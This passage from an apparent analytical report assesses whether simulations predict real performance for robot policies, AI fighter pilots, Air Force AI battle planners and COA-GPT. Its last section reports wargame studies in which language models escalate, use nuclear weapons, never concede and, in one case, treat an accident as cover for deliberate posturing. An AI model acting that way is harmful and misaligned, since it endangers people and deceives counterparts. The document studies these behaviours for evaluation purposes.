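The researchers chose the settings using the same 405 real runs on which they calculated the improved correlations, so these figures show how well the simulator fits those runs more than how well it would predict new ones. Testing it properly would take new policies or a new room. The best setting also made the simulated robots move exactly as told, which real robots never do. The researchers suspect that their model of movement errors didn't match the real ones. Still, the work shows that a few real trials can reveal a loophole and that closing it can help a great deal. Combat simulators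 have no comparable set of real runs for tuning.

### Strong and weak agreement in 2026

Some newer simulators start from a digital twin, a copy of one particular workspace. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) built one from a short video of a table with a robot arm. They tested three policies on two tasks: putting a block into a bowl, and putting a banana and a peach on a plate. Each policy had learned from 100 demonstrations per task in which a person steered the real arm.

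The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.98 for the block and 0.99 for the fruit. MMRV was zero for both, meaning that the simulated ranking matched the real one. But simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in five of the six comparisons, and equal to it in the sixth.

The test is small. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess would get the order right on both tasks one time in 36. Each policy had 15 trials per task, which makes one trial worth almost 7 percentage points, and most of the gaps amount to one or two trials. But all five gaps point the same way, so chance is a poor explanation for them. Sato and colleagues also deliberately widened the range of ability by including a policy trained from scratch, and the order is easier to get right when the policies differ a lot.

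Larger studies have found nearly as much agreement. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) also built simulated scenes from video and tested five types of policy on seven tasks, some of which needed two arms or several steps. The average correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.911, and the MMRV was 0.018. PolaRiS, an earlier method for building such scenes, was tested in the same comparison, and its correlation was more than 0.59 lower. Both methods copy real scenes, so a simulator modelled on a real place can still predict performance there poorly.

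Simulated and real rankings agreed only weakly in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed videos from a benchmark with a simulated and a real branch. Nine policies appeared in both branches, and the Spearman correlation between their two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the score. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation is about 0.58 for the share of tasks completed and about 0.18 for how far the policies got before they failed or finished. On the six shared tasks, policies generally got less far in reality, so this simulator overestimated real performance, whereas DREAM's underestimated it. The drop was largest for tasks that need precise alignment, such as hanging mugs or inserting tubes.

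The real tasks were very hard, which partly explains the weak agreement. The best policy, π0.5, completed 17 percent of them, and the others each completed less than 5 percent. These percentages are consistent with about 170 real trials for most policies. If so, only about five successes separated second place from joint sixth, and a few lucky trials could reorder most of the list. π0.5 came first in both branches on both scores, so someone using the simulation to choose a policy would have found the best one but learned little about how the runners-up compared.

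How the policies learned may matter as much as the quality of the simulator. Sato and colleagues compared policies that had learned from real demonstrations, and the SimFoundry researchers took policies made for real robots and tested them in simulation. None of these policies had a chance to discover and exploit the simulator's faults. Kadian and colleagues' policies had learned by trial and error inside Habitat, and their success in simulation was a poor guide to their success in the real world until the researchers tuned the simulator. Like Kadian's policies, a learned commander learns by trial and error in the simulator later used to test it, so the high correlations of 2026 are weaker evidence about commanders than they look.

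Training in simulation can still produce good robots. After training on 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the stronger of two policies in Sato and colleagues' study put a real block in a real bowl 93 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent after training on 100 human demonstrations. But the simulation-trained policy imitated planned movements that had passed checks for physical plausibility, so it had less opportunity than a reinforcement learner to exploit a loophole.

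Other groups have replaced the hand-built simulator with a neural network that predicts what the camera will see after each action. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) trained one on recordings of real robots handling objects such as rope and mugs, and found a strong correlation between policies' simulated and real performance. *RoboWorld* (2026) used the same idea to rank eight policies from a public leaderboard, and its ranking came close to the real one. The correlation between the two improved as the number and variety of trials grew. An army could try this with recordings of field exercises, but the network would learn how people fight in exercises, and it would have few examples of the unusual moves that a learned commander might try.

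### Does robustness carry over too?

Most of these studies compare ordinary success. A few also measure what happens when something changes, which is closer to the question about commanders.

The SIMPLER study (2024) varied scenes in several ways, both in simulation and in reality, to test robot policies trained with or without deliberately altered images. It found that simulation tracked the policies' robustness to these changes well. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies in familiar conditions, in new scenes, with new objects, and with both new. Across all combinations of policy and condition, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.91. The scores were also close to equal, so simulation predicted the level of performance too. But the correlation reflects differences between conditions as well as differences between policies. If new objects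 make every policy worse in both simulation and reality, that alone raises the correlation, even if the simulator is poor at showing which policy copes best.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements, on nine tabletop tasks. The researchers disturbed the tasks in four ways: they changed the lighting or blurred the image, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, or swapped in objects that were new to the policy. For each disturbance, they used Spearman correlation to measure how well three simulators reproduced the real ranking of the policies.

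| Disturbance | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed image | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Moved objects | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Reworded instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| New objects | 0.50 | Not tested | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking was exactly right for reworded instructions but useless for changed images. A simulator that predicts robustness to one disturbance may therefore fail to predict robustness to another, even with the same robots and tasks. SIMPLER, which had tracked robustness well in its own study, had the lowest average here.

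The general pattern is more trustworthy than any single result, because each policy had only five real attempts per task under each disturbance, or 45 per disturbance over nine tasks. Closely matched policies could easily swap ranks by luck. Shuffling five policies at random gives a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time.

The study also compared which disturbances did the most harm. For each policy, it set the least harmful disturbance to 0 and the most harmful to 1:

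$$I_d = \frac{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - S_d}{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - \min_{d'} S_{d'}},$$

where $S_d$ is the policy's success rate under disturbance $d$. In reality, new objects did the most harm, with an average of 1.00, and moved objects came next at 0.68. REALM gave 1.00 and 0.64. VLA-Arena gave 0.30 for new objects and 1.00 for moved ones, so a team that relied on it would have spent its effort on the lesser weakness. This scale leaves out the level again. A policy whose success falls from 80 to 78 percent under its worst disturbance gets a 1, and so does one that falls from 80 to 10.

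After the policies received extra training on ten simulated demonstrations per task, REALM matched their real rankings and pattern of weaknesses better than before. After twenty, it still ranked the policies fairly well but matched their weaknesses less closely than with no extra training. The researchers think the policies had fitted too closely to the simulated tasks and had, for example, become less sensitive to the wording of the instruction. If the same thing happens to commanders such as OpSim's, which trained on one simulated battle 212,000 times, a simulator could rank them correctly on ordinary performance and still mislead a tester about what would make them fail.

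### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Air combat is the nearest military case. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots from eight teams fought one-on-one in simulated F-16s, using only guns. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Some of its advantage came from the rules of the contest. The agents received exact data on the opponent's position, which a human pilot has to judge by eye, and Heron's agent was very good at head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

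DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then put learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to test flight software. The agents first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. The test team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16.

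The team increased the risk gradually, from defensive manoeuvres to attacks in which the two aircraft came nose to nose within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. The agents had to follow the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 but did not say who had won.

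The aircraft, the air and the opponent were now real, but the weapons were still simulated. The team got a learned agent to fight safely near another aircraft by repeatedly flying it, finding problems and fixing them. Because they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights, the results don't show how a fixed agent's simulated score compares with its real one.

In 2025, the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Helsing's agent, Centaur, in combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and missiles instead of turning behind each other. Centaur flew Saab's Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June. It steered the aircraft and signalled when the pilot should fire, and a safety pilot could take back control. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The companies varied the starting distance, speed and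 angle, and also switched off the data coming from command and control. This tested the agent's robustness in real flight, and a similar test would be useful for commanders, but the companies released no scores with and without the data.

Neither programme is known to have published paired simulation and flight scores, so outsiders can't calculate a correlation or an MMRV for AI pilots. The public accounts show that the aircraft flew, broadly what the agents did, and that the safety pilots did not have to step in during the X-62A's dogfights, but not whether the best agent in simulation was also the best in the air. The 2026 study *BVR Sim* doesn't provide paired scores either, because it was done only in simulation.

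### Why command is harder

An aircraft simulator is much easier to build accurately and check than a combat simulator. Engineers know the equations of flight and have measured how an F-16 responds to its controls at different speeds and heights. If the simulator predicts that a turn will take nine seconds and it takes ten, engineers can see the error in the flight recorder data the same day. Combat models have no equally well-established equations for losses on the ground.

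Trials in the air are also easy to repeat. Two aircraft can return to the same height, speed and distance within minutes, so testers can change one thing at a time and see its effect. Trials of military command are harder to repeat because a commander's decision at noon depends on what happened in the morning. Even if an army could put every tank back in place, the people on both sides would remember the previous trial.

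An enemy commander on the ground has more freedom than the opposing pilot had in the F-16 flights. That pilot was a colleague in an agreed exercise, flying a known aircraft under shared safety rules. An enemy commander can wait a week, attack the fuel depot, send false radio traffic or hide in a town. The flights also did not test the agent against an opponent searching for its weaknesses, which is the kind of opponent that beat the Go programs.

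A learned pilot's orders pass only through a control system, which carries them out within safety limits. A commander's orders pass through people, and engineers have no equation for how fatigue changes the way a platoon leader carries them out. They would have to measure how orders change as they move down the chain of command, and the results might differ between brigades.

Some parts of command resemble flying because they involve physical questions that an army can test repeatedly, such as how long a column takes to cross a ridge, how far a radio reaches in a valley and how quickly a drone finds a parked truck. An agent that only plans supply routes might transfer almost as well as one that flies. The case for transfer gets weaker as more of an agent's score depends on what people decide, and the score of an agent that commands a battle depends mostly on those decisions.

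### A paired test for commanders

An army could get better evidence than we have now without fighting a war. It could score several command systems in a simulator and then in field exercises against people trying to win, with lasers replacing bullets and trackers recording every vehicle's position. The robotics studies suggest what such a test would need.

Such a test would need more than two or three systems. With three, a simulator with no predictive value would still rank them correctly one time in six. With five, the chance is one in 120. The five should include a human staff and a rule-based program, since the Army's claims compare learned commanders with those. They should also include some closely matched systems, because one excellent commander and four terrible ones would produce a high correlation without helping anyone choose between two good ones.

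The testers would have to freeze every system and publish its simulated scores before the exercises begin. Otherwise they could adjust the simulator until it matched the results, as Kadian and colleagues did openly with their robots. They could tune the simulator on half of the exercises and keep the other half for the test.

Each disturbance would have to take the same form in the simulator and in the field. If a third of position reports arrive ten minutes late in the simulator, a third should arrive ten minutes late in the field. The same goes for jammed radios and decoy tanks. Each commander would fight with and without each disturbance, so that the testers could compare two rankings, one by losses under the disturbance and one by how many losses the disturbance added. To test for the kind of weakness found in the Go programs, the opposing force should also practise against a frozen copy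 of each system before a separate set of battles.

The main obstacle is the number of battles required. Suppose the losses of Alder and Birch, the invented commanders who lose four and seven units, each vary from battle to battle with a standard deviation of three units. Testers would then need about 17 battles per commander to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the true difference were one unit, they would need about 140. Even testing five commanders with a single disturbance would take 170 battles, because each commander would fight 17 with the disturbance and 17 without it. At one battle a day, each lasting eight hours like TigerClaw, that would take almost six months.

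Company or platoon battles would be more practical, because they need fewer people and several can fit into a day. The testers would have to vary the order in which the commanders fight, so that none benefits from facing an opposing force that is new to the ground or exhausted. Small battles leave out much of what a brigade staff does, though, so a ranking of platoon commanders might not hold for brigades. One solution is to run many small battles and a few large ones, and check whether both rank the commanders the same way.

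Besides losses, the scores should include whether the force achieved its mission, whether its fire would have hit civilians or friendly units, how long orders took to reach the troops, and how often officers changed or refused them. The report should give the correlations and the MMRV for each score, with and without disturbance, and the difference between simulated and real losses.

Even a perfect match between simulation and exercise results would show only that performance transfers to exercises. In an exercise, umpires decide what the artillery hit, lasers stand in for shells but don't behave like them, and nobody is afraid of dying. A bad match would be easier to interpret. If a simulator can't predict which commander does best in a mock battle on known ground, with friendly umpires and working instruments, there is little reason to trust its ranking for a real battle.

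## Air Force and Army experiments with AI planners

The US Air Force has run one part of such a test by giving people and software the same planning problems. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, give software companies two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. No aircraft flew the resulting plans, so the published scores depend on assessors' opinions of them. The Army Research Laboratory has run plans from its planner, COA-GPT, in the video game StarCraft II, and has since taken the planner to a large field exercise.

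### How the sprints worked

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) divides battle management into 13 functions, and each of the 2025 sprints, called DASH, covered one. DASH 1, in April, was about deciding what could be done about something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. DASH 2, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target, and DASH 3, in September, was about whole courses of action, which add supporting moves such as refuelling and suppressing air defences.

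*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how the Air Force measured the tools' effect. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual equipment, then used the new software on "similar but not identical" scenarios. The programmers watched the first run and, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, also tested their code in other wargames that resembled it. The Air Force's test is harder than the OpSim commander's, which reused the battle the commander had trained on, but it still favours software written for that kind of problem.

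In DASH 1, teams using the tools made decisions seven times faster on average, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did. Its errors were comparable to human errors. Practice may explain some of the extra speed, because the run without tools came first, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Two accounts of DASH 2

The official account of DASH 2 comes from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and from a statement by Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, the team's Space Force representative, gave reporters a less flattering account, published in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans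 can* (2025).

| | Official account | General Claude's account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under 10 seconds per recommendation, 16 times faster than people | About 8 seconds for a set of plans, against about 16 minutes |
| Volume | 30 times as many options as people; two vendors each produced over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour | 10 plans, against 3 from people |
| Quality | Errors on a par with human errors | Some plans not completely viable |
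| Room for improvement | One fix would have raised a vendor's valid plans from about 70% to over 90% | Two weeks was too short to build in all the checks |

The two accounts of quality can both be true, because the official one compares the software with people, while General Claude was talking about whether the plans would work. If people and software each get three plans in ten wrong, for example, their errors are on a par, but some of the software's plans are still useless. General Claude gave no error rate and did not claim that people did better. The official account doesn't include a human error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether "on a par" means that both did well or that both did badly.

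Even by the official account, one tool got about three in ten plans wrong. The figure of more than 90 percent is an estimate of how that tool would have performed after a repair, and no new trial has confirmed it.

Weather may explain part of the difference in tone. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy conditions. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron hosting the sprints, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data. An organiser could reasonably blame the missing data for such a mistake, but the missile would still miss. Finney also pointed out that a human planner would consider the weather without being told to. If he is right, people handle such gaps in information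 better than these tools do, but the Air Force has published no results comparing the two.

The speeds are harder to reconcile. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is 120 times faster, and 400 times faster per plan, but the official figure is 16 times faster. An airman who took part said the task took about 10 minutes without AI, which doesn't give 16 times either. Perhaps the official figure includes the time a person took to read the recommendations and choose one, but Ohlund attributed the speedup to the machines alone.

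Having more plans is also less useful than it seems. Each vendor's tool offered over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 per problem would be bad, and no battle manager has time to find out which. The tools ranked their suggestions, so people would mostly look at the top few. The most useful figure would be how often the top-ranked plan was valid, which the Air Force has not published.

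### The best machine and the typical human

The figure people now quote most comes from DASH 3, where the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for human plans (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). People typically took around 19 minutes to produce plans, while the AI systems took under a minute.

Seven teams brought tools, six from companies and one from the Air Force. The 97 percent figure is for the best of the seven tools, while the 48 percent figure is for the human participants as a whole. The Air Force has not published rates for the other tools or for the best human crew.

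The top scorer's result usually overstates its true rate, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. If seven tools each had a true rate of 80 percent and submitted 20 plans, the top scorer would reach about 91 percent on average. Luck can't explain the whole gap, though, because if all seven had a true rate of 48 percent, the same as the humans, the top scorer would reach only about 63 percent. The best tool probably did beat these people on these problems, but AI planners in general would not reach 97 percent.

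The number of participants and problems isn't public, but if the percentages are simple shares rounded to the nearest whole number, the assessors must have judged at least 29 plans from the best tool and 21 from people. With only 21 human plans, the margin of error on the human percentage would be about 21 points either way, or more if a few people wrote most of the plans. A 21-point margin would put the top of the human range at 69 percent, well below the tool's 97.

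The larger doubt is about the conditions in which the human planners worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund says the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems involving air, sea, space and electronic warfare, after a briefing of about 20 pages. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

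The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and the mix strongly affects the average success rate. Suppose people produced viable plans for 80 percent of familiar problems and 16 percent of strange ones. With equal numbers of each, their average would be 48 percent. With nine familiar problems for every strange one, it would be almost 74 percent. The organisers chose the mix, so the 48 percent depends partly on their choice.

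The software was new to these problems too. Ohlund's plausible explanation for its success is that people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure and the best tools did not. That advantage could well carry over to a real headquarters, where staffs also have too much to read. But the winning company had put every spreadsheet into a consistent format and translated all the written passages for its software. If enemy action or a new radar changed the data halfway through a battle, somebody would have to redo that work quickly.

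### What "viable" meant

The Air Force has not published a scoring guide for DASH 3. In its *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the Air Force Research Laboratory invited companies to take part and promised to assess speed, correctness, completeness, user experience and how many opportunities to make a decision the teams noticed or missed. The request did not define a viable plan or describe how assessors would settle disagreements. The Air Force has also not disclosed whether the assessors knew which plans came from machines.

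A definition might include the three criteria in COA-GPT's instructions, which require the model to explain why its plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable. A feasible plan can succeed within the time, space and resources available, an acceptable one is worth the resources and risks involved, and a suitable one achieves the objective. A bombing raid with enough fuel and the right weapons could be feasible but unacceptable because it would probably lose half the aircraft. If the DASH assessors looked mainly at feasibility, the 97 percent figure would be impressive evidence of keeping track of resources and constraints, but weaker evidence of good judgement.

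Expert opinion is also less reliable where no answer is clearly right. Phillips, Tanaka and Woods, writing about medical triage, note that experts may disagree about the best decisions in a mass-casualty emergency, or about whether a best set of decisions exists. They suggest comparing an AI system's choices with the consensus of human decision-makers. This comparison is useful, but it measures agreement with experts. A bad idea that all the experts share would score well, and a good idea none of them had considered might score badly.

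The Air Force could check its assessors with little effort by having them judge plans from past operations and exercises without knowing which ones had worked. If the plans they rated viable had succeeded much more often than the others, a high viability rate would deserve more weight. Even then, the test would cover only plans written by humans, and an AI planner may fail in ways less familiar to the assessors.

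Carrying out a plan can reveal problems that reading it can't. A tanker may arrive late, a pilot may misunderstand an order, or the enemy may move the target while the bomber is on its way. The briefing for DASH 3 listed each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. A plan could be valid by those numbers and still fail because the real chances were different.

DASH 3 also provides very little evidence about disturbances. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields and delays themselves. The Air Force Research Laboratory assumed in its 2024 notice that battlefield information is incomplete and inaccurate, but no public account of DASH 3 mentions jammed, late or false reports. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from a language model), which is encouraging, but the tools were working from clean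 data that people had checked.

The published figures also compare software with people, but the Air Force wants to use the two together. The most relevant rate, for plans that people had corrected with the software's help, isn't public. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. According to Breaking Defense, Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

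### Longer chains in 2026

Writing a course of action is only one of the 13 functions, and errors can build up from one to the next. If each function worked 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected mistakes, a chain of three would get everything right 91 percent of the time and a chain of 13 only 67 percent. The real figure could be higher because a later tool or a person may catch an earlier error.

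The Air Force began testing such chains in May 2026. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an experiment called MASH that linked the three functions from the 2025 sprints, with different companies' tools passing results to each other. One captain said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task had taken a week earlier. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results. Neither account includes a viability rate for the chain.

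*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes another DASH, held in July 2026. According to Henley, the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement in the middle of the action. Such changes are more useful for testing command than noise in a map image, because they can forbid a plan that was lawful minutes earlier. Software at the event measured each run as it happened, so the Air Force may have the data to show whether the tools or the people coped better, but it has not released any accuracy figures. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A single viability percentage will mean less for those problems.

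### COA-GPT, from StarCraft to Fort Irwin

COA-GPT's first evaluation had one big advantage over DASH in that it ran the plans in a simulator. For each version of the planner, the researchers generated five plans for the TigerClaw river crossing and ran each ten times. The game is nearly deterministic, so those 50 runs are closer to five separate tests than to 50.

COA-GPT took heavy losses in the simulator, a weakness that would have been hard to see on paper. The researchers suggest this happened because it gave each unit only one order, while its rivals could keep adjusting. The human expert also steered units with a mouse and keyboard throughout each of 15 battles, so some of the human's advantage may have come from better control rather than a better plan.

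Human help accounts for part of COA-GPT's near-expert best score. The researchers gave the model the same two comments on every plan. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The second was to hold one bridge with the scout, split the remaining ground units into two groups, and attack the enemy's artillery. The second comment was already most of a plan, so the score reflects both the model's planning and its ability to turn an officer's idea into orders.

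The enemy was easy to plan against because its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. *COA-GPT* lists a more responsive enemy and more varied terrain as future work. Unlike the earlier learned commanders, a language model can take in a new map without further training, but these experiments don't show whether its plans for a new map would be good.

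Two years later, the laboratory took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin in California, the setting of the simulated NTC battle. The exercise there, Project Convergence Capstone 6, involved about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. The 4th Infantry Division fought an opposing force over rugged ground in great heat. The exercise was mainly a test of a different system, the Army's new command-and-control network.

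The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an interface that lets leaders at several levels draw on a shared map to show the software what they want. A caption describes the laboratory as experimenting with shared planning in real time. The interface addresses a real problem, because a planner that misunderstands its commander will plan for the wrong mission, even if it plans well.

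The announcement was published on 29 July 2026, the last day of the laboratory's part in the exercise. It includes the claim that COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but no performance results such as measured times, ratings of plans, casualties or a comparison with a human staff. There is no public account of the division carrying out a COA-GPT plan against the opposing force. The 2024 scores can't substitute for these results, because researchers can now swap the software's components freely, and the version at Fort Irwin may have had little in common with the one that played StarCraft. An exercise with live opponents was a good opportunity for the kind of paired test that robotics researchers use, but the laboratory has not released results from any such test.

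### Judging machines against people

Supporters of AI planners can fairly object that this holds AI to a standard that human staffs don't have to meet. People also write bad plans, as DASH 3 showed. Officers learn much of their job in wargames against colleagues playing the enemy, and no one requires a new lieutenant's exercise scores to predict performance in war. Delay is also dangerous, because even a good plan for intercepting a missile is useless if it comes too late.

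An AI planner could save lives by drafting plans faster than people do, even if its plans were no better. Suppose that a person takes 19 minutes to draft a plan, and that a colleague takes another five to check it and sends back every bad one. If 48 percent of the drafts are viable, getting a good plan takes 50 minutes on average. Software that drafted in one minute, with the same viability rate and the same check, would need only 12.5 minutes. If 97 percent of its drafts were viable, it would need about six.

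The outcome in that example depends on whether the colleague catches the software's errors. General Claude described the errors in DASH 2 as subtle, and a checker who has come to rely on the software may miss them. Any bad plans that get through would reach the field four times as fast.

Comparing AI planners with human planners is still useful, because humans are the realistic alternative. The comparison shows which did better under the organisers' conditions, but not whether either would do well in war. Human planners, whatever their score, also have a record in real wars. Officers trained in exercises have gone on to fight, and armies have been able to see what their training got right and wrong. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the Army's casualty forecast proved far too high, yet the campaign succeeded. One war doesn't prove that the training worked, but armies can compare their training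 with the results of many wars. AI planners have no public record of this kind.

The 48 percent in DASH probably understates what an ordinary staff achieves, since air forces would have noticed long ago if more than half of all human air plans failed in operations. The figure is most likely low because people normally work on more familiar problems, with their own systems, and others correct their drafts before anyone takes off. The best tool has no comparable operational history, so it is unclear whether 97 percent overstates what it would achieve.

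For some of the problems that DASH posed, officers' record in past wars is a weaker guide to how they would perform, because few living officers have planned a battle that combines satellites, cyber attacks and jamming against an equal opponent. An air force might reasonably try AI planners on these problems first. It would still have to allow for the risk that every headquarters running the same program will make the same mistake, such as sending infrared missiles into cloud, whereas officers' mistakes differ from one person to another.

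## Language models as decision-makers in simulated crises

The Air Force sprints tested planners on one side of a fight, with no machine planning against them. Other researchers have put language models in charge of every side in a simulated crisis, with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear war. Some of these studies also test disturbances that can't be defined by a limit on pixel changes, such as a deadline, a missing report, or an accident that only one side knows about.

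### Fourteen days, eight nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of interaction between eight invented nations. In each game, one language model ran all eight nations. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, and a separate language model then summarised the consequences. They ran ten games for each of five models in each of three starting situations (neutral, after an invasion, and after a cyberattack), 150 in all. Newer models have since replaced all five.

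Each action earned points for escalation: −2 for calming things down, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The researchers added up each nation's points for the day and averaged them over the eight nations. No model's score fell significantly over the 14 days in any situation. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral situation, and in some games the score jumped by more than half in a single day.

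| Model, neutral situation | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, so it isn't typical of the models that companies sell.

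Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average escalation score of the five models, even though it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 used no violence but scored more than twice as high. The score is a sum over actions, and the published counts imply that GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions as Llama-2-Chat. Fifteen acts of posturing also add as much to the score as one nuclear strike. A buyer who ranked the models by this score would have preferred Llama-2-Chat to GPT-4.

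Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models. They suggest the models may have picked up a bias from academic writing on international relations, which is mostly about how conflicts escalate, but they didn't test this.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) directly compared models with national security experts in a single simulated US–China crisis. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models also did not properly account for differences between opponents. These early 2024 models are obsolete too, so neither study shows how often a current model would escalate.

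### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Payne's own experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have also overtaken. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states. Every pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

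Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games. That figure includes alerts and posturing as well as more serious actions, so it isn't the rate of nuclear use. The next table gives that rate for each model, as a percentage of the 14 times the model played a side.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
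|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases, one for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Payne added random accidents, in which the program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model. His main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to these accidents. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program changed both to all-out war. Some of his footnotes instead describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice. If the main text is right, only Gemini chose it deliberately.

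Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The most accommodating choice models made was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. This may be partly because every game produced a winner, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede. A real government, by contrast, can lose a disputed province and still think it did better than by fighting a nuclear war.

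The most useful result concerns GPT-5.2, which behaved like two different players depending on whether the scenario set a time limit.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of the highest level reached (maximum 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 17% | 100% |

The sample is small, and if deadlines made no difference, a split in wins this lopsided would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Payne also points out that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But the change in nuclear use is very large, and a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was restrained.

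Its opponents made that mistake. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the 19th and final turn, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not acting on its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose the nuclear campaign that the accident rule then turned into all-out war.

Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the models didn't always try to undo the damage. After one of its own accidents, Claude reasoned that the opponent couldn't know the move was unintended, which might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

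### Forbidden targets and missing reports

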